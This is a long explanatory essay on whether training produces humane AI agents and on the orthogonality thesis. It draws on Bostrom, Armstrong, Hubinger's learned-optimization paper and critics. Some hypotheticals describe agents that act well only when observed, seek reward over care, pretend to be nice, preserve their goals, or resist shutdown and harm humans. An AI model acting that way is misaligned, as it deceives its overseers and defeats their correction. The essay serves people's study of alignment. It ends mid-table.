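# Whether optimization tends to produce humane agents, and what the orthogonality thesis implies

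## What does it mean for an optimization process to produce a humane agent?

An optimization process searches among candidates and keeps those that score better on some criterion. Natural selection is one, and its criterion is reproductive success. An animal's suffering affects selection only where it changes how many descendants the animal leaves. Yet natural selection produced human beings, who run hospitals for strangers, pass laws against cruelty to animals and sometimes die for people outside their own families. The other main example is gradient descent, which engineers use to train almost all present-day AI systems. Given that natural selection produced creatures who care about one another, it is reasonable to ask what kind of agents gradient descent will produce.

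In his 2008 dialogue *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, asks how natural selection could produce minds that are appalled by the suffering it allows. An elephant starves when its last teeth wear out, and a dying gazelle feels its pain in full because numbing it would not lead to more offspring. The dialogue's answer is that every kind of human love evolved through ordinary selection, and that the outcome looks like a marvellous coincidence only because people judge it by the values selection gave them. Yudkowsky adds that a single twinge of empathy is enough to make a mind nicer than evolution.

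Some people infer from the human case that search and training may tend to produce caring agents in general, and that AI developers should get them more reliably than evolution did because they actually aim at good behaviour. Judging that inference requires understanding how evolution and AI training work, and how a process that scores one thing can produce an agent that wants another.

### Natural selection and gradient descent, step by step

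The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1985 wording of three conditions for natural selection: members of a species vary, offspring resemble their parents, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* illustrates the process with wolves. Some wolves have longer legs than others, and their pups tend to inherit the difference. The long-legged wolves catch some prey that the others narrowly miss, so they raise more pups, and the genes for long legs become more common in the next generation. After enough generations of this, the wolves look as if somebody had designed them for running.

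Natural selection builds complex things, but it is not a mind of any kind, and no step in the process requires one. Yudkowsky therefore has to ask where it belongs on the map of all possible minds he draws in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*.

People easily forget this and expect the process to find the solution they would have found. Some biologists before 1966 believed that predators would evolve to limit their own breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), Michael Wade later selected for groups of flour beetles with small populations in the laboratory. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than breed less. This was a good solution by the selection criterion, but a humane person would hardly have thought of it.

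Gradient descent works on a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeats three operations:

1. Run the network on some examples and compute a score for its outputs. Usually the score is a loss, a measure of error, so lower is better.
2. Compute the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount.
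3. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient).

Suppose a toy network has one weight w and the loss (w − 3)². If w starts at 1, the loss is 4 and the gradient, 2(w − 3), is −4. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. The next step brings w to 1.72 and the loss to about 1.64. Training a large AI model uses the same arithmetic on billions of weights at once. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a higher reward by moving the weights to raise the expected reward.

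Readers of *Optimisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether gradient descent counts as selection. One objected that it has no pool of candidates, no culling and no competition. Another replied that it in effect chooses among all the small steps open to it, and that both gradient descent and evolution move locally with little or no foresight. The differences between the two processes matter for how far one can reason from evolution to AI. They matter less here, because both processes keep or discard changes by a criterion that acts on what the candidate does.

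### Why the agent can want something else

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched among possible caps for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Most organisms are more like the cap than the designer. A plant, for example, responds in ways that natural selection settled long ago.

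Some products of an optimization process are themselves optimizers. They consider possible actions and choose those that score well by a standard of their own. Human beings are the standard example, and a neural network could be another. The goal such an agent pursues is its learned goal. The selection criterion is the score that the outer process uses to keep or change candidates. Hubinger and colleagues call the selection criterion the "base objective" and the learned goal the "mesa-objective", and these terms are common in later writing on AI safety.

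They write the relation between the two in a pair of expressions, on the simplifying assumption that the agent is perfectly good at getting what it wants:

θ* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the set of weights, π_θ is the agent's policy (its way of acting), O_base is the selection criterion and O_mesa is the learned goal. On the first line, training picks the weights whose policy scores best on the criterion. On the second, the agent picks the policy that best serves its learned goal. That goal affects the score only through the agent's behaviour, so two agents with different goals and the same behaviour get the same score.

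In one toy case, an agent in a maze earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door during training happens to be red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore lead to the same behaviour in training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the trained agent may go to the doors or to the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, it is still just as good at navigating mazes.

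The learned goal can therefore differ from the criterion, and there are reasons why it often will. One is that a stand-in for the criterion may be much easier to pursue. Evolution's criterion is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, the success of an organism's genes in spreading, including copies carried by relatives. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about this fitness. To see why it should not stub its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. It is far easier to build a child who dislikes pain. *Thou Art Godshatter*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. By then, brains had long rewarded sweet and fatty food, sex, status and the company of allies. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned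 how to get those things. That is why people who want sex and a small family use contraception, even though it makes no sense as a way of spreading genes.

Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. They also leave open whether an agent must search internally to have a coherent goal. The distinction still holds despite both reservations, because it requires only a process that scores behaviour and an agent whose behaviour has some aim.

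### What humane values require

An agent has humane values if it cares about the welfare of others as an end, including others too weak to repay or retaliate.

The words "as an end" exclude a farmer who keeps his cattle healthy only for the price they will fetch. His cattle may live well for years, but he will neglect them when neglect becomes cheaper. The clause about weakness is there because trade and fear of reprisal can explain a good deal of decent conduct between equals, but not decent treatment of an infant with no family or an animal in a laboratory. Everyone around a much more powerful agent is in the same position as the infant and the animal.

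Good behaviour under observation is evidence of humane values, but the evidence is weak when the agent has something to gain from looking good. Obedience is a separate trait, and developers should not mistake it for humane values, though they may have good reasons to want an obedient AI system. A guard who does whatever the warden orders will be gentle or brutal depending on the warden, whereas a humane guard would refuse some orders.

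Humane values are also only a fraction of human values. People want novelty, music, rank and revenge too. An agent that didn't care about music could still be humane, while one that faithfully copied an ordinary person's values would have that person's grudges and favouritism as well as their sympathy. There is also no single set of human values to copy. *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses how widely people's values differ, and adds that an engineer who wanted a repeatable result would see this variation as a bad sign.

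### An agent that shares its food

Suppose developers train an agent in a simulated village. The agent gathers food that it could use itself, and it lives beside weaker neighbours who can give it nothing in return. An observer watches every episode, and the agent receives a reward whenever it gives food to a hungry neighbour. After thousands of episodes, it shares every time.

It could have learned to care whether its neighbours eat. It could have learned to seek the observer's approval, or to seek the reward. Each of these goals predicts every act in the training record. They separate only in situations that the record does not contain:

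| Situation | Cares about neighbours | Seeks approval | Seeks reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer watches, sharing earns reward (training) | shares | shares | shares |
| Observer gone, no reward | shares | keeps the food | keeps the food |
| Observer gone, a sensor still pays the reward | shares | keeps the food | shares |
| Observer now disapproves, reward unchanged | shares | keeps the food | shares |
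| Agent can raise its reward count directly | shares | shares while watched | raises the count |

Another million episodes like the first row would not help. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case, in which pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later and the reward depends on the lamp. Anyone who studies the timing can tell from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But an agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants light both press as often as they can, so training based only on their behaviour cannot favour one over the other.

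The developers could add episodes in which the observer seems to have left. Rewarding the agent for sharing when it believes it is alone will train against pure approval-seeking. Reward-seeking is harder to remove this way, because only scored episodes change the weights. After training, the developers can use tests without a reward to tell the goals apart, provided the agent does not recognise them as tests.

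The three goals need not be equally likely. When the record fits several goals, which one the agent learns depends on other factors, such as which is simpler for the network to represent, which it found first, and what it had already learned from other data. Hubinger and colleagues expect these pressures to favour simple proxies in many cases, though they call part of their argument informal. The agent could also end up with more than one of the three goals, just as many people share food partly out of sympathy and partly to be well thought of.

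### Four claims that people run together

When somebody asserts that optimization produces humane agents, the assertion may be any of these:

- Humane agents are possible.
- Humane agents are the usual result of optimization.
- People can produce humane agents on purpose.
- The methods now in use will produce humane agents.

If some human beings meet the definition of a humane agent, then an optimization process can produce one, because evolution produced humans. Hardly anyone in the debate denies this possibility. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so it allows for humane agents as readily as for cruel ones.

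The claim that optimization usually produces humane agents is far stronger, since it covers many processes and many criteria, and one species is little evidence for it. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, a page in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rejects the claim, partly on the ground that kindness depended on details of human biology and ancestry. Soares's *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) argues that many things other than kindness could have served the same function for human ancestors.

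Whether people can produce humane agents on purpose is an engineering question. Boudry (2025) observes in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions leave open what makes some variants reproduce more than others. Nobody chooses this in the wild, but breeders choose it on farms, and AI developers choose what to score. Their choice fixes the selection criterion but not the learned goal, which is the difficulty the food-sharing agent illustrates. *Human Values Are Contingent* is pessimistic, but it treats the task as hard rather than impossible, and expects that many decades of research and unlimited retries would make it more tractable.

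The claim about current training methods is the one with practical consequences, and none of the other claims establishes it. Optimization could usually produce humane agents even if current training does not. Humane agents could also be rare in general, with current training, which starts from human writing and then rewards considerate answers, being one of the exceptions. Human kindness shows that humane agents are possible, but applying this to a particular AI system takes a further argument. If kindness was an accident of primate history, that counts against humane agents being the usual result of optimization, but it doesn't show what happens when designers deliberately reward kindness.

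## What does the orthogonality thesis say, and what does it leave open?

The orthogonality thesis is the standard reply to the many people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is right and then do it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its usual wording.

### Bostrom's wording and its exceptions

Bostrom (2012) states the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like the x and y axes of a graph, so a position on one doesn't determine the position on the other. Bostrom writes that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have "more or less any final goal". A very intelligent agent could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as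 possible.

By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (finding actions that achieve a given end). Some philosophers use "rationality" in a more demanding sense, in which certain ends are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who plans sensibly but does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom prefers the narrower notion because he wants to know what different systems would do, and an agent can change the world a great deal even if it is irrational by every moral or prudential standard.

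The words "more or less" cover several exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complex goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), goes further and writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as a wish to impress people who want the agent to be less efficient, and goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. Agents of low intelligence need no separate argument, since an agent can always be made stupider. None of these exceptions covers kindness or indifference to others.

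The orthogonality thesis covers only final goals. Bostrom pairs it with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals often have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. Nearly any long-term project goes better if the agent survives, acquires resources, improves its own thinking and keeps its present goals. An agent that wants paperclips has a use for land, energy and metal that people also need, even if it hates nobody.

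### The weak and the strong form

*Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment with many entries by Yudkowsky, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. It uses a thought experiment in which an alien credibly offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would know to estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield and to look for plans with high yields. They would also know to grow food, because starving workers would make few paperclips.

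If someone paid you to make paperclips, you could work out how to do it. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is that there could therefore be an agent that does the same reasoning because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of its own workings.

A simple model of planning shows why this is plausible. An agent rates each plan π by its expected score:

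E[U | π] = Σ over outcomes o of P(o | π) × U(o)

P(o | π) is the probability that plan π leads to outcome o, and U(o) is how much the agent wants that outcome. Knowledge of the world goes into P and the goal goes into U. Suppose a steelworks can turn its steel into either 900 paperclips and no ambulances, or 100 paperclips and 20 ambulances. An agent that wants only paperclips picks the first plan and one that wants only ambulances picks the second, but both need the same knowledge of steel. Real agents may not separate knowledge from goals in this way. Strong orthogonality requires only that, for each workable goal, some agent can perform about as well as if it kept them separate.

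The strong form could be false while the weak form is true. This would be the case if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because some defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are, making it less intelligent than a person who makes paperclips for money. Special difficulties in keeping the goal, or in building successors that share it, would also count against the strong form. Goals that nobody could achieve do not count against it. One of the article's examples is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. It also doesn't matter that some designs suit only some goals, because the thesis requires just one suitable design for each goal.

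Researchers disagree about how large a handicap would refute the strong form. In the comments under the article, Yudkowsky counts the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and have about equally advanced technology. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, had understood the thesis to mean that the handicap shrinks to nothing as agents become more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if it required only 50% efficiency.

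Christiano suggests several ways in which the strong form could fail. Agents that want only to reproduce and extend their influence might have an advantage, because an agent with any other goal would have to keep suppressing internal processes that spread for their own sake. The best learning algorithms might work only for goals about the agent's own sensory input. Complex goals might also be harder to consult than simple ones. These failures would hurt an agent with human values more than an agent with a crude goal, so Christiano regards most plausible failures of orthogonality as bad news. A small handicap would not matter much, though. In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and luck typically shifts a project's productivity by a factor of two. A 5% handicap lowers a project's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%.

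*Orthogonality is expensive*, a LessWrong post, argues that the thesis is a poor guide to real systems. Systems become good at a task efficiently by exploiting its structure, whereas complete generality across all tasks takes far too many resources, so developers should not expect fully orthogonal systems by default. This is a sound reason to doubt that engineers could swap a capable system's goal for any other without loss, but a weaker reason to doubt that a capable paperclip maximizer could exist, since such an agent could specialise too.

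### What each argument supports

Arbital's article lists its arguments roughly from weakest to strongest. It also checks whether they prove too much, by testing if they would work equally well for a capable mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

The most general argument for the thesis is that the space of possible minds is vast. Human brains are all built on one plan and occupy a tiny part of that space. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and any one of them could disprove the claim that no mind has some property. This is a useful correction for anyone who pictures AI as a foreign people with its own tastes. But the same reasoning suggests that some possible mind believes 2 + 2 = 5, and that mind might be feeble. The article concludes that the argument supports at best an "ultraweak" form of the thesis, in which minds with strange goals are possible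 but might be weak or defective. One commenter compares the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many whole numbers.

A better argument comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who noticed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The fact that it is sunny gives people no reason to go outside unless they also think sunshine is good. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" is a factual question, so an agent can answer it without any view about what is good. *Orthogonality*, a page in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the point with imaginary birds that evolved to consider a nest correct when it holds a prime number of stones. An alien that steers toward something else isn't trying to answer the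 birds' question about which numbers are correct, so it doesn't disagree with them about thirteen.

Hume's gap supports the weak form and part of the strong one, because it explains why a strange goal need not make an agent's beliefs about the world less accurate. The comparison with 2 + 2 = 5 is also less damaging here, since an agent that gets arithmetic wrong will predict badly, while one with a strange goal need not. Hume also held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom takes this as support but doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

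An agent must also decide which facts are worth finding out, and here instrumental convergence helps the argument. A paperclip maximizer with no curiosity would still study physics, because if we can see that physics leads to better paperclip factories, a competent maximizer would see it too. It therefore wouldn't fall behind more inquisitive rivals by neglecting physics. It could also pretend to be nice for as long as that helped. The argument supports the strong form for an agent's everyday work, but leaves open what happens when the agent examines its own goals.

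The story of Gandhi and the pill illustrates such reflection. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. He refuses it because he foresees that he would then commit murders, which would be terrible by his present values. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become a lover of humanity, because there would then be fewer paperclips. If the argument works, reflection protects final goals of every kind, including humane ones, which removes one way the strong form could fail.

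An agent may still gain from changing its goals if others can inspect them and will make deals only with agents that value keeping promises. It may also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, as people sometimes do. A commenter on Arbital argues that the story shows that agents will try to keep their goals, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while keeping them.

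The last argument is that, given unlimited computing power, theorists can write exact formulas for agents that pursue whatever goal they insert. Some of these agents can reason about their own successors and still keep the goal. According to Arbital, the best such designs in early 2017 needed computing time that grew roughly as an exponential of an exponential, which makes them useless in practice. But they still refute the claim that every possible mind must come to care about all sapient life. To save that claim for realistic agents, someone would have to argue that engineers can make the designs efficient only for kind goals, and no one has shown why that would be so. Christiano accepts that unbounded agents are probably orthogonal and calls this the only robust argument for the thesis, but he points out that nothing about efficiency follows from it. Strong orthogonality is therefore plausible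 for realistic agents but not proven.

### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong argues from agents that could exist to agents people could build. His argument goes as follows:

1. **Agents in theory.** AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes any reward signal it receives, though no computer could run it. Imagine giving something like AIXI a goal G and asking it to design a real-world agent that serves G. If it succeeds, the design is a physically possible agent with that goal. Anyone who denies that such an agent can exist must believe that a motivated human society with a million years and vast resources would also fail to build one.
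2. **Human-level AI.** If some person has had a goal, then people able to build human-level AI could build one with that goal, for example by copying the person's brain. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. People's instrumental goals range further still, because someone with a gun to their head will put all their skill into almost any task. A designer could combine the threatened worker and the holder of the gun in one program, which would then pursue whatever the gun holder measured.
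3. **Superhuman AI.** Suppose people can build an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. They could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask what each available action would lead to and then choose the best one for G. The combined system would pursue G with superhuman foresight.

In the last step, Armstrong distinguishes two ways of denying the thesis. Convergence is the claim that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a few goals. Incompleteness is the claim that there are large categories of goals no such superintelligence could have. He argues powerfully against convergence, because designers who saw their AI's goals drifting would try hard to stop it, and convergence would require them to fail every time. He admits that the argument works less well against incompleteness, and that he has not proved the thesis for agents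 people could build. This concession matters because incompleteness is enough to refute the thesis, and Christiano worries that humane goals might be among the excluded goals.

According to a note on the LessWrong draft, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong wanted people who expect a smart AI to discover the right morality to give positive arguments for that view rather than assume it. He tells AI designers that the relevance of the thesis to them is "mainly limited to a warning".

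### Which agents can exist and which a process produces

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It leaves open how often a training method produces each combination, which depends on the method. If a developer trained a thousand highly capable agents by the same method, the thesis would be true whether 990 of them turned out humane or only one did, because it only requires that capable agents with other goals can exist.

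A neural network's abilities and goals take shape together, because the same adjustments to its weights can change both what it can do and what it tends to pursue. In some older programs, engineers can set the two largely separately. For example, a chess program may rate positions with a handwritten formula, and a programmer who put a minus sign in front of it would get a program that tries to lose. A neural network has no such formula to edit, so certain goals might regularly accompany certain abilities, even if every other pairing remains possible.

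Bostrom did not think that the thesis makes motives unpredictable. He describes three ways of predicting them:

- **Design.** If the designers are able to give an agent a particular goal, one can predict that it will pursue that goal.
- **Inheritance.** If engineers create a digital mind by copying a human brain in detail, the copy may keep the motives of the original, even after they make it more intelligent. Bostrom urges caution, because the copying or the later enhancement could corrupt those motives.
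- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Even without knowing an agent's final goal, one can often expect it to seek the things that help with most goals.

Predicting an AI's goals from its design is reassuring only if designers can instil the goals they want, and Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that this would be easy. Inheriting human kindness is the most direct way for an AI to become humane, but Bostrom had copies of human brains in mind, whereas a language model learns to imitate human writing.

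Instrumental reasons predict an agent's methods better than its motives, and they may not predict even its methods very precisely. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalizes the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals and finds at least some truth in it. But the claim's predictive value may be limited, because we cannot always tell which options would give an agent more power without knowing something about its final goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

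Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, draws some evidence from actual reinforcement learning systems, which developers can train to become very good at maximizing more or less any reward function, including foolish ones. Some systems that play video games have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points without playing the game as its makers intended. Dung infers that goals and skill are independent in such systems, but he assumes that a system's learned goal matches its reward function. Without that assumption, his evidence shows only that a system can become very skilled when trained on a foolish reward function.

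Dung also leaves open whether developers could train the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need with just any reward function. If only some reward functions produce such abilities, then the need for broad competence indirectly limits which goals a superintelligence can have. It might even be very likely, though not certain, to have good goals. Dung grants that this would fit the letter of the thesis but not its spirit, and would undermine arguments that AI threatens human survival.

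### From possibility to likelihood

Arbital concludes from the thesis that it is possible to build a nice AI, but also possible to try and fail, in which case the AI will not automatically decide to be nice. Both conclusions contradict the idea that all AIs end up with the same goals whatever their makers do.

The optimistic conclusion does not follow from the thesis alone, because a design can exist in principle without people being able to find it. The article therefore lists a separate claim, that at least one method within human reach would allow a free choice of goal. The warning is easier to defend, because if an agent ends up caring only about its reward, greater intelligence will make it better at getting reward, and means-ends reasoning will not lead it to care about its neighbours. But the warning applies only after such a failure and leaves open how often failures occur.

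Critics charge that advocates of the thesis shift between weaker and stronger claims. When challenged, the advocates defend the modest claim that a highly intelligent agent could have bad goals. Elsewhere, they treat the thesis as showing that AI has a substantial chance of being dangerous, or even that intelligence and goals have no statistical relationship at all. On that last reading, a superintelligence's goals would be like a random draw from an enormous range, very few of which leave room for human beings. The name encourages the confusion, since statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". So does some of the wording in the founding papers. Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals probably means that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but it is easy to read as saying that all goals are about equally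 likely.

The orthogonality thesis is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* rightly pointed out. People sometimes read too much into instrumental convergence as well. In a discussion of *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, a commenter objected to the statement that the "vast majority" of goals lead to harmful behaviour. Bostrom had written only "a wide range", and the commenter saw no good justification for the stronger claim. The commenter added that people who really know nothing about a future AI should start from the record of earlier technology, which is that "we build things that do what we want".

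At the end of his paper, Bostrom writes that it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that only calculates the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. This claim about likelihood does not follow from the thesis. It rests on a separate judgment that simple goals are easier to build into a machine. For a system that learns its goals, whether that is true depends on which goals its training makes easy to learn.

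Defenders reply that they never meant the thesis to establish a probability by itself. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, treats it as one premise in the standard argument for catastrophic risk from AI. Yudkowsky used it in the same way when he asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of several statements he denied. His other premises were instrumental convergence and the possibility that AI systems will gain abilities very quickly, and he then gave further reasons to think the problem is hard. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Other writers argue that training searches among many possible goals, only a few of which are humane.

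The reply answers the accusation of bad logic, at least for writers who supply the other premises. It also means that anyone who thinks humane agents will be rare, or that they will be common, has to show this from facts about how developers train AI systems. The thesis rules out one argument for optimism, which infers good goals from high intelligence alone.

Some optimists reject the thesis itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Some moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover those facts and act on them.

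## Could intelligence itself push an agent's goals in a humane direction?

If moral realists are right that there are objective moral facts, a superintelligence should be better than people at discovering them, just as it should be better at chemistry. One might naturally hope that it would also behave better than people do.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

To get from moral facts to a humane machine, one needs all of these premises:

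1. Some moral facts hold for every agent, whatever its goals.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. Grasping a moral fact gives any rational agent a motive to act on it.
4. This motive is strong enough to overcome the agent's other motives.
5. The moral facts favour humane conduct.

The claim that grasping a moral fact motivates any rational agent is a form of moral internalism. An argument from moral facts to humane goals needs both internalism and moral realism, the view that there are such facts. If there were moral facts but grasping them motivated nobody, a superintelligence could know them all and not act on them, as a historian can know the rules for a Roman sacrifice without wanting to perform one. If moral judgements always motivated but there were no moral facts, an agent that judged it right to make paperclips would want to make them, and no amount of thinking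 would reveal a mistake.

Philosophers have long disagreed about internalism. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) cites Kant, who held that greater rationality brings better moral insight and better motivation, and Hume, who denied it.

The usual reply to internalism is that an agent can predict moral judgements without sharing them. For example, an AI system that negotiates for a landlord, and whose only goal is high rents, will do better if it can predict which demands tenants will call unfair, since tenants who feel cheated complain or move out. With enough practice, it might predict their judgements better than any moral philosopher. It could also use this skill to find unfair terms that tenants won't notice.

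An internalist can answer that the negotiator doesn't really grasp that the terms are unfair, only that tenants would call them unfair. That may well be right, but if the negotiator predicts and plans as well as anyone, then an agent can be extremely intelligent in Bostrom's sense without real moral understanding. To save the argument, the internalist would have to name a task that only agents with such understanding can do well. Predicting events might be one, if moral facts help explain them, as when people say that a regime fell because it was unjust. But an agent could study injustice just to predict revolts, as the negotiator studies unfairness to raise rents.

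*The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with an objection from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He argues that if you accept the thesis in practice, you can't regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. But education usually works on people who already care about something relevant. Someone who dislikes causing pain may stop boiling lobsters alive after coming to believe that they feel it, but a sadist could use the same fact to cause more pain.

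The remaining premises are no easier to defend. Many people sincerely believe they should give more to charity but don't, so an agent can have a moral motive and not act on it. The moral facts might also be unwelcome. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments, for example in an evolutionary framework, that human extinction would be ethically best. They don't advocate this position, and they add that a superintelligence might reach this conclusion without harming anyone. Even so, anyone who trusts a superintelligence to find the moral truth is also assuming that this truth is good for people.

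If every premise held, a sufficiently intelligent agent would be humane even if nobody had designed it to be. But if only minds far beyond the human level reliably discover and obey the moral facts, an AI system could be intelligent enough to be dangerous without being intelligent enough to be reliably humane.

### Müller and Cannon on two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon mainly criticize the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. In their reconstruction, its two premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both premises, but only if each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is Bostrom's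 means-ends reasoning. If the premises use the word in different senses, the argument is invalid.

They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. The general may give up a battle to win the war.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. If it means instrumental intelligence, the AI looks less dangerous, because an actual chess program has no information about anything beyond its board. Writers on AI risk imagine a chess computer that realizes it needs electricity and seizes the power supply. But a computer that can reason about things outside the game seems to have general intelligence, so it is unclear why it would not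 also question its goal.

They list the thoughts of "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary, vastly improved Go program, to show how arbitrary the stopping point is. In the argument for AI risk, the program can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently can't think that world domination may cause suffering, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

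The orthogonality thesis does not rule out any of these thoughts. A Go program that sets out to dominate the world needs to foresee that people will suffer and resist. It can also ask whether some things are more important than Go, but if winning at Go is all it wants, it will judge them by that standard. In another of Müller and Cannon's examples, an adult lets a child win at chess so that both can enjoy the game. The adult looks beyond winning because he cares about the child's enjoyment, while the Go program considers things outside the game, such as power cuts, because they could make it lose. Both find things relevant because of what they already want, so the program can think about its goal at length without finding a reason to drop it.

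Müller and Cannon consider a similar reply and associate it with relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other. But the reply doesn't depend on relativism, because even if some goals really are better than others, a Go program could have this information and carry on as before. Müller and Cannon also discuss moral insight without moral motivation, and ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation would be dangerous at all. But an agent without moral motivation can still have other goals, as a Go program has the goal of winning.

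The case that intelligence can change an agent's goals is stronger for people. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and stop, because people have many desires, and reflection often settles a conflict between them by weakening one. An AI system with several learned goals might change in the same way, but the result would depend on its starting goals. If those included some sympathy, reflection might strengthen it or lead the system to abandon it.

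If Müller and Cannon are right, one argument that AI poses a risk of human extinction fails, but that would not make any AI system humane. They warn that highly capable instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

### Goals that depend on a picture of the world

Jessica Taylor also criticizes strong orthogonality, but her argument doesn't rely on moral facts. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she rejects both strong orthogonality and what she calls the diagonality thesis, that all agents' final goals tend to converge as intelligence increases. She argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree. In her view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed.

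One of her reasons is that consistent values require intelligence. Suppose an animal prefers figs to nuts, nuts to berries, and berries to figs. A trader can charge it a small fee to swap its nuts for figs, another to swap the figs for berries, and another to swap the berries for nuts. The animal then has its nuts back but has paid three fees. A cleverer animal would notice and change its preferences, but reversing any one of the three would solve the problem, and the trades give it no reason to choose one over another. Avoiding such losses pushes an agent towards consistent values, but consistent values can still be cruel.

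Taylor also argues that an agent's choices don't reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. Ann and Ben each have room in their bag for an umbrella or sunglasses. An umbrella is worthless in the sun, and sunglasses are worthless in the rain. An item's score is its value multiplied by the chance of the weather it suits:

| | Chance of rain | Umbrella in rain | Sunglasses in sun | Umbrella's score | Sunglasses' score |
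|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/4 | 9 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 3/4 | 3 | 6 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

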